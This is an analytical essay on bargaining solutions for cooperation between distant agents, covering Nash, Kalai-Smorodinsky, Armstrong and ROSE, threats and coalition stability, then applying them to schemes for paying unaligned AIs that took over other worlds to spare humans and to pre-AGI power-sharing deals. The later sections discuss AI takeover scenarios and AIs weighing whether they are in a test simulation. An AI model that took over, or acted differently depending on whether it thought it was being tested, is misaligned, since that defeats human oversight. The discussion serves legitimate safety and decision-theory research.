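Suppose Ana and Amy share a goal and Ben has a different one. Without a deal, Ana and Amy each have a utility of 2, since each benefits from what the other does, and Ben has 1. By cooperating, the three can produce one more unit of utility to divide between the two goals. Ana, Amy and Ben could each gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, and their utilities become (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution maximizes the product of the three gains, in which the gain for the shared goal appears twice, so the utilities become (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (The paper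 gives Ben's utility here as 2.3, which must be a misprint, since there is only one unit to divide.) Treutlein thinks it is wrong for Ana and Amy's goal to get only half when there are two of them.

His objection is convincing if Ana and Amy each contribute something, but less so if Amy has no resources and merely agrees with Ana. The Nash solution would still count her, and Treutlein acknowledges that anonymity can require treating parties equally even when they contribute very different amounts. Oesterheld suggests making the gains for each value system proportional to the resources its supporters invest. A version of the Nash solution could do something similar by raising each party's gain to a power before multiplying.

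### Armstrong's solution

Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) proposes setting each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point (what it gets without a deal) and 1 at its best possible outcome, then maximising the sum. Kalai and Smorodinsky use the same scale, but Armstrong's method doesn't require each party to get the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Armstrong illustrates this with a slug that has one leaf and a civilisation that controls a galaxy. The slug could gain enormously if the whole galaxy produced leaves, so its utility function is divided by a huge number and has almost no influence on the sum. He thinks this is appropriate because the civilisation has nearly all the power. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the scale as the amount a party would pay to move from the default to controlling every decision.

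In Ana and Ben's case, Ana could gain three times as much as Ben, so his utility counts three times as much as hers. Her cause then gets 10% of the resources in each place, which is the share she owns. She still gains, because the same resources do more good when spread over two places.

| Method | Ben's weight relative to Ana's | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | | 1 | 3 |
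| Range or variance normalisation | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.38 |
| Nash | 1.82 | 1.92 | 3.51 |
| Armstrong | 3 | 1.26 | 3.79 |

Armstrong's solution can leave a party worse off than no deal, although it doesn't here. Suppose Ana has 1 unit of resources and Ben has 1.01, and their utilities are proportional to the resources their causes receive. Pooling their resources would make them go 10% further, for a total of 2.21. Both would gain from an even split. But Ana could gain up to 1.21 and Ben only up to 1.20, so each unit counts slightly more if it goes to Ben's cause. The solution gives his cause everything, and Ana's utility falls from 1 to 0.

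Treutlein rejects the solution mainly because it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. He also disputes Armstrong's argument that adding utilities gives agents more in expectation. As in the example of the two games, the Nash solution doesn't sacrifice expected gains if the parties apply it before they know what choices they will face. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) shows that a solution similar to Armstrong's, which scales each bargainer's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises the total, is optimal in two senses. But a high total doesn't give Ana a reason to accept 0 when she already has 1, unless she can expect to gain often enough in other cases.

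### Should an improbable party count for less?

So far in this section, we have assumed that Ana and Ben both exist. If Ben may not exist, multiplying his utility by the probability that he does makes no difference to the Nash solution, which doesn't depend on the scale of each utility function. The probability can still matter because it affects how much the parties expect to receive from each other, and because they can raise each party's gain to the power of that party's probability of existing.

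Harsanyi and Selten developed a version of the Nash solution in 1972 for bargainers who don't know each other's type. As Treutlein recounts, they derived from a set of axioms that each type's gain should be raised to the power of that type's prior probability. For two types with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the rule maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^(3/4) × (x₂ − d₂)^(1/4).

In the earlier example with a common and a rare type, this formula raised the payoffs from (0.75, 0.25) to about (0.92, 0.39). If both types' gains were raised to the same power, the result would be about (0.88, 0.48), and the rare type's gain would be 0.23 instead of 0.14. Even then, the common type's utility would have 1.8 times the weight of the rare type's, compared with 2.4 times when the probabilities are the powers.

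The main argument for using the probabilities is that the solution shouldn't depend on how finely we describe the types. Suppose we divide the common type into three equally likely types that differ only in eye colour. If every type's gain had the same power, the common type's gain would now appear three times in the product, and the rare type would get less. With the probabilities as powers, dividing a type doesn't change the solution. Treutlein adds that a more probable type can expect to occupy more universes, so it seems reasonable ex ante for it to count for more.

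This is a good argument when types are value systems spread over many places. It is weaker when the question is whether a single party exists at all. Suppose Ana certainly exists, Ben exists with probability 0.25, and each has one unit of resources. If Ben exists, he knows that Ana does too. We can compare the two versions of the Nash solution, using what each party expects if it exists:

| Power of Ben's gain (Ana's is 1) | Ana gives | Ben gives, if he exists | Ana's expected gain | Ben's expected gain, if he exists |
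|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 38% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

When the powers are equal, Ben already has to give more than twice as much as Ana, because his gift is worth only a quarter as much to her in expectation. Using his probability as a power makes his terms worse again, and he can object that this second adjustment doesn't compensate Ana for any further risk.

We can also keep Ben's total weight from depending on how finely we describe him, without penalising him for being improbable. If he might have brown or black hair, we can divide a total power of 1 between the two possible Bens, in proportion to how likely each hair colour is if he exists. Harsanyi and Selten's theorem is about two players who both exist and are unsure only of each other's type, and Treutlein acknowledges that it doesn't apply directly to his own model. So the theorem doesn't establish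 how much weight to give a party that may not exist.

The choice depends on whether the parties want the deal to be fair ex ante or at the interim stage. Ex ante, Ben's gain matters only in the quarter of cases where he exists, so a party who might turn out to be anyone would want it to count for less. At the interim stage, Ana is dealing with a Ben who either exists or doesn't, and if he does, he has as much to gain or lose as anyone else. An agent reasoning from this standpoint therefore has little reason to discount his gain beyond what already follows from each party's expected gains. Both parties gain under either version, so neither has to refuse.

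### A solution that others would also choose

Agents who can't talk to each other need a solution that is fair and that each expects the others to choose. A *focal point*, or Schelling point, is an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station.

Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could play this role for distant civilisations. It has a short formula, and several sets of plausible conditions lead to it. In a model where the parties take turns making offers and each step carries a small risk that the talks break down, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution as this risk approaches zero. He thinks the conditions that single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for more than two parties look more contrived.

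As further evidence, Treutlein reports that searches of the academic literature for models of this kind found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution. He grants that this may be partly because Nash was famous and his solution came first. I would give the search results very little weight, because the papers all come from one planet, where economists read each other's work. The Nash solution's short formula is better evidence, since others could discover it independently, but adding up the utilities after scaling each from 0 to 1 is a short formula too. Treutlein calls the argument informal and says that it rests on psychological plausibility.

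A focal point has to rule out choices that merely suit whoever makes them. Oesterheld warns that if you accept a scale because you know it benefits you, your choice is weak evidence about agents who know it would harm them. When Ben has nine units, Ana would like equal weights best and Ben would like Armstrong's. If each uses their favourite in their own place, Ana ends up with 1.66 and Ben with 3.55. Both still gain, and agreeing on one set of weights could give each only about 2% more.

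Ana and Ben lose very little if they honestly disagree about which impartial rule to use. This looks reassuring, because Treutlein leaves open how much the parties lose if they choose different solutions. But if Ana picks her weights because they suit her, she should expect Ben to do the same. The weights that suit her best aren't in the table, because she does best at home by giving Ben's cause no weight at all. If both reason this way, there is no deal.

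*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a method for agents who honestly disagree about fairness. You accept the outcome you consider fair, such as (100, 100), where your payoff comes first, and also outcomes such as (98, 99) or (96, 98). Each of these is less fair to you than the one before, but also worse for the other agent, so it can't gain by exaggerating its claims. If the other agent makes similar concessions, the two of you can usually meet in between. Distant agents can't exchange such offers, so they would have to predict each other's concessions as well as each other's ideas of fairness.

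Even agents who have all chosen the Nash solution may need another focal point to carry it out. In another of Treutlein's examples, Ana and Ben each have one unit of utility to divide between the two of them in any way, and both get nothing without a deal. They can reach the Nash solution, (1, 1), if both keep their unit, both give it away, or both divide it evenly. But if Ana gives hers away while Ben keeps his, she gets 0 and he gets 2. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, since they require constant returns at exactly matching rates, and he suggests that the even division would stand out.

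Small errors about the options matter less, because the Nash solution changes only gradually as the feasible set or the disagreement point changes. Widely different estimates of the disagreement point are more serious. If Ana thinks Ben would have had 2 without a deal, rather than 3, the product formula allocates almost 40% of her resources to her own cause, while Ben still expects her to keep 23%.

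## What happens without a deal, and whom to include

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both start from what each party would get without a deal. In an ordinary negotiation, this is what happens if the talks fail. For example, the workers strike, or the buyer goes to another shop. Ana and Ben never talk, so each has to guess what the other would have done without considering compromise.

There are at least three ways to choose the disagreement point:

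- Each party serves only its own goals. This is the Nash equilibrium, and Treutlein considers it the natural choice, because agents would act this way if their decisions were independent.
- Each party adopts the threat that most improves its bargaining position. John Nash proposed this in 1953. The parties choose what they would do without a deal, knowing that the Nash bargaining solution will then start from those choices.
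- Each party gets the best it can secure if the others make the compromises that are worst for it. Treutlein suggests this one. The others may form any groups they like and neglect the party completely, but each group's plan has to be Pareto optimal for its own members, so nobody does harm just to make a point.

When Ana and Ben have one unit each, all three disagreement points are (1, 1), with Ana's utility first. The worst either can do to the other's cause is neglect it, which they would do anyway.

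Suppose that Ben can also damage Ana's cause where he is, which would lower her utility by 0.5 and his by 0.1. He has no reason to do this for its own sake, so the equilibrium is still (1, 1), and the Nash solution is still an even split worth 1.41 to each. But if the disagreement point takes Ben's threat into account, it becomes (0.5, 0.9), and the solution gives Ana 1.27 and Ben 1.54. If he could do three times as much damage for the same loss of 0.1, Ana would get only 0.99, which is less than the 1 she gets when they leave each other alone.

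Treutlein has an example of this too. Calling the two players Ana and Ben, the payoffs are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben serves himself | Ben does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Ana serves herself | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

If the disagreement point is the equilibrium, (3, 3), the Nash solution is (4, 4). If threats set the disagreement point instead, Ben threatens harm, because carrying it out would lower his payoff by 1 and Ana's by 6 compared with the equilibrium. Ana's best reply is to plan on serving herself, so the disagreement point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution from there is (2.5, 4.75), where Ana always cooperates and Ben does so a quarter of the time. Ana gains 5.5 and Ben 2.75 relative to the threat point, but Ana's 2.5 is less than the 3 she would have had if each had served themselves.

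### Should agents ignore threats?

Nash derived his threat point from several conditions, one of which is that a player can never benefit from having fewer options. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, argues for giving up this condition, which also underlies a related solution for players who can pay each other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If you do have one, your opponent can demand that you swerve sometimes, so the extra option makes you worse off.

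Diffractor also points out that someone who makes a threat doesn't want to carry it out. They choose it only because they expect the other side to give in, and if talks sometimes failed, they would wish they had chosen a different fallback. Diffractor proposes starting from an equilibrium, where each side's fallback is its best response to the other's, but many games have several equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to pick one. This matters less for distant agents with additively separable utilities, because the best way for each to serve itself doesn't depend on what the others do.

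A commenter on the post objects that this argument won't convince an updateless agent. The policy "do harm if they refuse" may have the highest expected value for such an agent. If so, the agent would carry out the threat despite the loss, just as it pays Omega.

Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much. People often can't commit to acts they would regret, rational agents should arguably resist coercion, and nobody in evidential cooperation makes an explicit threat. But he proves that the Nash solution from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium. If Ana believes that Ben is likely to do harm unless she cooperates, cooperating is her best choice, even though she ends up with less than 3. So we can't rule out threats just by requiring the parties' beliefs and choices to be consistent.

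There is a better argument against counting threats if the parties reason alike. If Ana lets threats influence her terms, she should expect similar agents to do the same, including those who can threaten her. When both can do the same damage, the threats cancel out and the solution is again an even split. When only one can do damage, the two end up with 1.27 and 1.54, which average slightly less than 1.41. An agent who doesn't know which side it will be on therefore gains nothing from a policy of counting threats, and loses if anyone carries one out. This won't persuade an agent who already knows it is good at doing harm, but it also has less reason to expect its victims to reason as it does.

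Anyone who wants to ignore threats has to recognise them. Suppose Ben's factory pollutes a river that Ana cares about. If he runs it because he wants what it makes, the pollution is part of the equilibrium, and he does her a favour by stopping. If he built it so that she would pay him to close it, the pollution is a threat. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on what we take as the default. So we can't use the idea of a threat to find the default without an independent account of what Ben would do for his own reasons.

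### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), which is meant to avoid rewarding threats and which Treutlein recommends for further study. Its main idea is that you should give others enough to match what they could get by pursuing their own goals, but nothing extra for being able to hurt you.

In a simple case, Ana can do nothing except pay Ben, and Ben has three options:

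| Ben's option | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 3 |
| Selfish | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful | −10 | 3 |

Without payment, Ben would choose the selfish option and get 4. Ana therefore pays him 1 to choose the helpful one, and both end up with 4. The harmful option doesn't affect this result. If threats counted, Ana would start from −10 and Ben from 3, and they would divide the gain of 15 equally, so Ana would end up with −2.5 and Ben with 10.5.

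Starting from the equilibrium, (0, 4), and dividing the gain equally would also ignore the threat, but a small change in Ben's preferences could then change the result greatly. If Ben comes to enjoy doing harm slightly, so that the harmful option is worth 4.01 to him, it becomes his favourite, and the equal division leaves Ana with about −3 and Ben with about 11. Under the ROSE value, Ana pays him only one more cent, so he has little to gain from cultivating a taste for hurting her.

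If both parties can act, we work out what happens when each moves first and average the two results. If they can't pay each other, the weights on their utilities in the weighted sum serve as exchange rates.

The ROSE value doesn't stop every threat. Someone who can arrange for damage to occur only if the other party makes an unwelcome choice may still profit, but the profit is limited by what the threatener gains from the choice they want, however severe the damage. In the simple case, Ben gets no reward for having a helpful option, which may seem unfair. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so agents who can't talk to each other may pick different ones.

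### Groups that would do better on their own

With three or more parties, some may prefer a smaller deal that leaves the others out. Distant agents can arrange one without meeting. If Ana concludes that people in her position should cooperate only with Bens, she has evidence that similar agents will conclude the same.

The *core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no group can improve on for all of its members by making its own deal. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can lie outside it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the following options, where the numbers are what each option produces for Ana, Ben and Cleo:

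| | Serve own goal | Help Ana and Ben | Help all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Ben | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Cleo | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | not available |

Without a deal, Ana, Ben and Cleo each get 3. Under the Nash solution, Ana and Ben devote two thirds of their effort to helping all three and one third to helping each other, while Cleo keeps serving her own goal. Ana and Ben then get 4.33 each, and Cleo gets 5.67. Cleo gains twice as much as either of the others, although she contributes nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives her the largest gain.

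But Ana and Ben can secure 5 each by helping only each other, whatever Cleo does. The outcome is then (5, 5, 3), which is in the core. Cleo gets exactly 3 in every core outcome here, because anything more has to come from Ana and Ben, and she can't give them enough in return.

### When cooperation harms an outsider

Cleo loses nothing in that example if Ana and Ben leave her out, but she loses a lot in another of Treutlein's examples. There, when Ana and Ben serve their own goals, each produces 5 for themselves and, as a side effect, 5 for Cleo. If they help each other instead, Cleo loses that benefit.

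| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves only itself | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana and Ben help each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana and Ben help all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Everyone prefers the last plan to the equilibrium, and it is the Nash solution if we start from the equilibrium. But Ana and Ben can get 8 each without Cleo, so they have a reason to abandon the plan. No plan gives Ana and Ben at least 8 each and Cleo at least the 15 she gets at the equilibrium, so no stable outcome gives everyone at least their equilibrium payoff.

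Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point. Cleo can't claim that she would have 15 without a deal, because if she isn't included, Ana and Ben will probably make a deal with each other. Finnveden's procedure for asymmetric cases had the same problem.

However, a core does exist if we change the assumption about outsiders. Treutlein uses Herbert Scarf's 1967 result to prove that with additively separable utilities, there is always at least one outcome that no group would leave. The proof assumes that a group that leaves can count on each outsider only for the least that outsider would do for the group's members under any Pareto-optimal plan of any group the outsider might join. Outsiders may neglect those who leave, but they don't punish them. In the example, Cleo can then count on only 5, so (8, 8, 5) is stable.

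The theorem gives no rule for choosing among stable outcomes. Treutlein's proposed disagreement point uses the same assumption about outsiders. He suggests that it leads to a stable solution, but it doesn't in his own examples. In the first, his point is (3, 3, 3), the same as the equilibrium, so the Nash solution is still (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and Ana and Ben still prefer their own deal. In the second, his point is (5, 5, 5) and the resulting Nash solution is (7, 7, 11), but Ana and Ben can still get 8 each without Cleo.

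Choosing a disagreement point in the core would guarantee a stable agreement, because a group that can't improve on the disagreement point can't improve on an agreement that is at least as good for everyone. But no core outcome can be improved for everyone at once, so whoever chooses the disagreement point makes nearly all of the decision, leaving little for the bargaining solution to determine.

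### How to check a proposed compromise

Someone who wants to know whether a compromise would hold together can go through the following steps:

1. Calculate what each party would get from the compromise, using that party's own utilities and beliefs.
2. For each party, estimate the least that every other party would do for it under a sensible deal that excluded it. Count neglect, but not harm that someone would do only as a punishment.
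3. Add what the party could achieve for itself at home. If the total is more than the compromise offers, the party has no reason to join.
4. Repeat this for every pair and every larger group, using the best plan its members could make among themselves. If some plan is better for all of them, change the terms in their favour or leave out a party that costs them more than it brings.
5. Check that the whole plan is Pareto optimal.

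If Ana, Ben and Cleo have one unit each and the usual square-root utilities, an equal division in all three places gives each of them a utility of 1.73. Any two of them could get only 1.41 each by themselves, and one alone would get 1, so no pair or individual would do better by leaving the compromise.

Three parties can form seven groups, but ten can form 1,023, so nobody will check every group in a large compromise. It makes sense to start with groups whose members give the rest much more than they get back, since they have the most to gain by leaving.

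### Agents who can receive but not give

Now suppose Cleo has no resources, while Ana and Ben still have one unit each. If all three count as parties, the Nash solution gives Cleo's cause one ninth of the resources in each place. Her utility rises from 0 to 0.67, and Ana and Ben get 1.33 each. They could get 1.41 each by leaving her out, so the compromise fails at the fourth step.

Even a small contribution changes this. If Cleo has 0.04 units in a place of her own, the Nash solution gives Ana and Ben about 1.42 each, slightly more than they can get without her, and gives Cleo 0.88. Nobody has spent anything on Ana's or Ben's cause in Cleo's place, so the first resources there do a lot of good. With these utilities, Cleo is worth including on the Nash solution's terms if she has at least about 3% of what the others have.

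Before excluding an agent as unable to give, Ana should check whether it could help anyone in the group, since it doesn't have to repay the same agent that helps it. She should also consider everyone who shares that agent's values, because a cause whose supporters are powerless in one place may have powerful ones elsewhere.

If nobody with Cleo's values can do anything for anyone else, Ana and Ben gain nothing from her participation. They may still help her because they care about her, but then her welfare is already part of their goals and they don't need a compromise to protect it. They may also have a reason to include her if they make the deal before they know which of them will end up without resources.

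### Wider inclusion is not always better

Lukas Gloor argues in a post for CLR, the Center on Long-Term Risk, that there is no overriding reason to maximise the number of participants in a compromise, so Ana need not include every party that brings something. Each participant gets only a share of the others' attention, and this share shrinks as more value systems join. Each also has to find out what all the others want and how to help them. The gains come from shared priorities and from things that some agents can do unusually well for others.

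The example of Ana and Ben shows how much depends on the cost of learning about the others. If n agents in separate places have one unit each and divide everything equally among n causes, each gets a utility of √n, so including more agents is always better. But suppose that each agent has to spend 5% of its resources on understanding each additional cause. The utility is then

√(n × (1 − 0.05(n − 1))).

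Each agent ends up with the most, about 2.35, when there are ten or eleven participants. With twenty, each agent spends 95% of its resources on research and ends up with 1, the same as it would have had alone. Gloor accepts that including everyone would be best for agents with unlimited computing power.

He advises cooperating mainly with value systems we know well, such as those on Earth. We are probably better at helping them, and if we follow this rule, we have reason to expect distant civilisations to help the value systems they know. This is a reasonable bet for someone with common values, but it doesn't help causes that few others know.

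Choosing whom to include to suit yourself has the same drawback as choosing weights that way, and Gloor calls this mistake "superrationalizing". For instance, people with popular values may look only for projects that benefit many value systems, because this is easy and favours them. If Ana leaves out every cause that is hard to understand, she should expect agents who find hers hard to understand to leave her out too. Gloor suggests sometimes choosing an unfamiliar value system at random, with a probability that reflects how common it is, and spending some time finding out how to help it. This limits the time spent on research without excluding rare causes altogether.

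## Two applications: insurance between civilisations and early agreements on power

Two proposals about advanced AI raise most of these problems. In one, civilisations that keep control of their AI compensate the AIs of civilisations that lost control, so that those AIs spare the inhabitants. In the other, people or states that already exist agree on how to share future resources before they know who will end up with them.

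### Paying another world's AI

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) addresses the fear that an AI will take over the world and kill everyone. Suppose humanity avoids this in some possible worlds because its AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want. The survivors could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build an AI that would take over, realistic enough that a young AI can't tell whether it is in one. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the people alone, the survivors give it ten real planets. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible then has a reason to spare the people in its world, because doing so loses it one planet if that world is real and gains it ten if it is a simulation.

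Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade. Both sides can gain because the AI values every planet equally, while many people would give up ten distant planets to save the one where their friends live. He acknowledges that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who would rather fill all ten with happy lives.

In the comments on the post, Ryan Greenblatt turns the idea into mutual insurance between civilisations. In a simple example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. Each civilisation agrees that if it keeps control, it will spend up to a thousandth of its future resources on paying the other planets' AIs to spare their inhabitants. The people on a given planet then die only if all three civilisations lose control, so their risk of death falls from one half to one eighth.

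Nate Soares, who is sceptical of the scheme, restates Greenblatt's argument with larger numbers. Each civilisation in the pool offers a millionth of its resources if it survives. If only one in a thousand survives, each survivor has about a thousand others to rescue, which leaves a billionth of a universe for each. Suppose the AIs also charge a factor of a thousand to cover distance and transaction costs and to make the offer better than rival ones. What remains is

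10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

or a trillionth of a universe to spend on each doomed civilisation. Another of Soares's calculations implies that a universe has roughly 2⁷⁵ stars' worth of matter, so a trillionth of it is nearly 40 billion stars. This is plenty if people only want to keep their own planet. The deal is therefore worth having for humanity, provided that the others let it join.

### Fifteen per cent or 2⁻⁷⁵?

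Other civilisations have a reason to let humanity join the deal only if it has something to offer. James Faville points out that present-day humans can neither predict aliens nor rescue them. The party to the deal is therefore humanity's successor, the aligned AI that would provide the promised help if humanity succeeded in building it. In his example, this successor has a 15% chance of ever existing.

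Soares thinks this is the wrong number. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches that are all real. Giving humanity a 15% chance of success can reflect uncertainty about whether the problem is so easy that nearly all branches solve it or so hard that nearly none do, rather than a belief that 15% of branches succeed. If it is hard, success might take 75 lucky quantum events, each as likely as heads on a fair coin, and only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches would have all of them. Soares chose 75 because the survivors could then barely secure a single star for the branches that failed, even if they traded everything they had.

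Suppose the successor would give away a millionth of its universe. A partner who counts it at 15% values this promise at nearly six million billion stars, but at 2⁻⁷⁵ the promise is worth only a millionth of a star, or about a third of the Earth's mass if the star is like the sun. Humanity is then in Cleo's position when she had no resources, and the other members do better without it. They might still save us out of kindness, which Soares and Greenblatt both consider more likely to work than trade.

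The 15% is an ex ante probability, while 2⁻⁷⁵ accounts for the facts that settle the outcome. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join a cancer insurance pool. The smoker can argue that the others would have accepted him before anyone knew who had a tumour, but they will answer that they don't smoke. Greenblatt replies that you would want to join at age ten, before you started smoking. He also compares the case to a counterfactual mugging that depends on the twentieth digit of pi. You could look up the digit, but an updateless agent still pays, and he thinks every civilisation would prefer to make the deal before thinking further about its own chances.

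Soares doesn't object to updatelessness itself. He suggests thinking of such an offer as compensation for making a decision that doesn't depend on a certain fact. You should accept if the compensation is worth more to you than using the fact. You usually lose little by ignoring a late digit of pi. But a civilisation's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons, so it would lose a lot by ignoring its competence. He thinks a competent civilisation will see the pool as a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print.

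Faville answers that the successor AI has to make this decision, and that its makers' competence is not central to how it thinks. A partner could consider all the physical facts about a civilisation's history up to roughly the present. It would set aside only some of the logical facts that determine whether such a history leads to an aligned AI, much as it might set aside a digit of pi.

This is a good answer to the complaint that ignoring the facts would cripple the partner's reasoning. But a partner who already knows the facts has reason to ignore them only if it judges policies by the prior.

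The number 2⁻⁷⁵ also depends on when we start counting branches. Matolcsi and Greenblatt point out that Soares himself works on preventing an AI takeover. Suppose his existence reduces the risk by one in ten billion. A single quantum event before his birth could have decided whether he was born, so the share of surviving branches, counted from then, should be far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares replies that the figure seems much more likely to him if we start counting years back rather than decades back. Starting earlier adds survivors, but they are less closely related to the people who die, and their resources must cover more doomed populations.

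### Correlated failures, rival bids and unknown partners

Soares has three other objections that would matter even if the partners used the 15%. The first is that the members may all fail together. If takeovers on Greenblatt's three planets were perfectly correlated, the risk would stay at one half, because whenever one planet fell, none would be left to rescue it. Soares suspects that humanity mostly dies in worlds where the problem is far too hard for any civilisation like ours, so a pool of similar civilisations would fail too.

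Greenblatt replies that even in the worst tenth of the worlds where humanity fails, more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours should keep control. Neither of them has much evidence for his estimate, but the calculation works even with very pessimistic numbers. If only one in a billion survived, there would still be about 38,000 stars for each doomed civilisation. However, sparing people may also delay the AI's expansion, and the AI could lose far more from the delay than from giving up their planet. Matolcsi concedes that if only one branch in a billion survived, it would be hard to compensate the AI for even a year's delay.

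Another problem is that the AI may receive better offers, and competent civilisations may have better uses for their insurance budget. Soares imagines a civilisation where a small group of rogues might launch an AI too early. The civilisation could work out exactly what that AI would want and make it an offer, which is a much more attractive use of the budget than saving strangers. Faville replies that an AI can use the resources it gains from one deal in others, so it often needn't choose between them. He accepts that the deal fails if finding the partner takes too many resources, or if the AI strongly dislikes what it has to do in return.

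The AI may also compete with the survivors. Lucius Bushnaq points out that after a takeover, it could run its own simulations, which would give a young AI less reason to believe that humans were testing it. If the AI was very likely to win, it also has far more resources across the possible worlds than the humans. Matolcsi answers that simulations take few resources, while rewarding the AIs in them takes many. Some humans would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one to keep it.

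The last difficulty is identifying the right partner. A distant civilisation doesn't know which AIs took over or what they want. Soares argues that each yes-or-no question it can't answer halves the amount it can direct to the right AI. After twenty such questions, only about a millionth would reach the right AI.

Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants corkscrews, and neither knows which of them is in a simulation. Each should give up a planet for a good chance of getting ten, so the trade works without a precise match as long as the AIs can't tell the difference. The two men agreed to let judges settle the matter for $100, but Soares conceded the point while they were still working out the terms. He accepted, for example, that the survivors could look for nearby life that was about to launch a dangerous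 AI and use that as their sample.

### Would the survivors pay?

Even if an AI accepts the offer in principle, it has to believe that the survivors would keep their side of the bargain. Matolcsi himself worries that, a million years after escaping disaster, he might no longer see why he should spend ten good planets to save one, so he wants to commit his future self now.

Wei Dai objects that nothing we can do today would bind anyone in that future. He compares Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would usually keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. But Dai points out that money has diminishing returns for us partly because we run out of good ways to spend it. Future utilitarians who can put every planet to equally good use would lose much more by giving up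 the same fraction.

Some commenters don't think a commitment is needed. One argues that a young AI also won't know whether the survivors would reward it, and might put the chance at one half. An offer of ten planets is then worth five in expectation, which is more than the one planet the AI gives up. Greenblatt says a commitment matters only under fairly narrow assumptions, and Buck Shlegeris would promise only to think carefully about the scheme after the danger has passed.

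The insurance proposal depends on the third step, whether a deal still binds once the parties know the facts. Humanity exists before it learns whether it will succeed, unlike the agents in Armstrong's case of insurance against never existing. But it can't sign a deal that binds its successor. The successor has to make sacrifices for strangers after learning that it never needed their help, and the strangers' successors have to be willing to do the same for us. If they all judge the deal by what they know at that point, any rescue has to come from kindness or from some other trade.

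### Sharing power before anyone has it

Ordinary insurance avoids this problem because people sign the contract before they know who will need it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) considers similar contracts about the outcome of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast. Such a period might create vast new wealth or let one country dominate the rest.

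In the main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing 0. Without a deal, each expects a utility of 2, which is as good as having 100 units for certain. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units.

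The gains shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side should accept and what remains after both receive it.

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Forethought proves that, on average, the amount left to divide can only fall while the parties wait, whatever the current odds. The proof assumes that the parties share an estimate of the odds and update it rationally, so they can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction. They lose more when the odds become more lopsided than they gain when the odds become more even.

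Suppose the odds are even now, but news will soon move the US's chance to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the parties wait for the news before signing and use the Nash bargaining solution, the stronger side gets about 8,850 units and the weaker side 1,150. Before the news, each side values this prospect as much as about 3,200 units for certain. That is over a third less than the 5,000 each could get by signing now, but far more than the 100 each gets with no deal.

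The parties don't have to agree on the odds. Each prefers an even split as long as it thinks its own chance of winning is below about 92.5%. Even if each is 90% sure that it will win, both still prefer the deal, because losing is so bad under logarithmic utility. With square-root utilities, as we saw, the same overconfidence can make a deal impossible.

### Insurance and stakes between individuals

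Individuals can also gain from early deals through ordinary insurance between people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose that Ana and Ben will each have 100 units if the economy grows enormously and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Ana's utility is proportional to her resources, while Ben's is logarithmic. In Forethought's numbers, Ben pays Ana 30 units if the economy grows, and she pays him 8 if it doesn't. Her expected resources rise from 55 to 66. Ben valued his original gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values the new one as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

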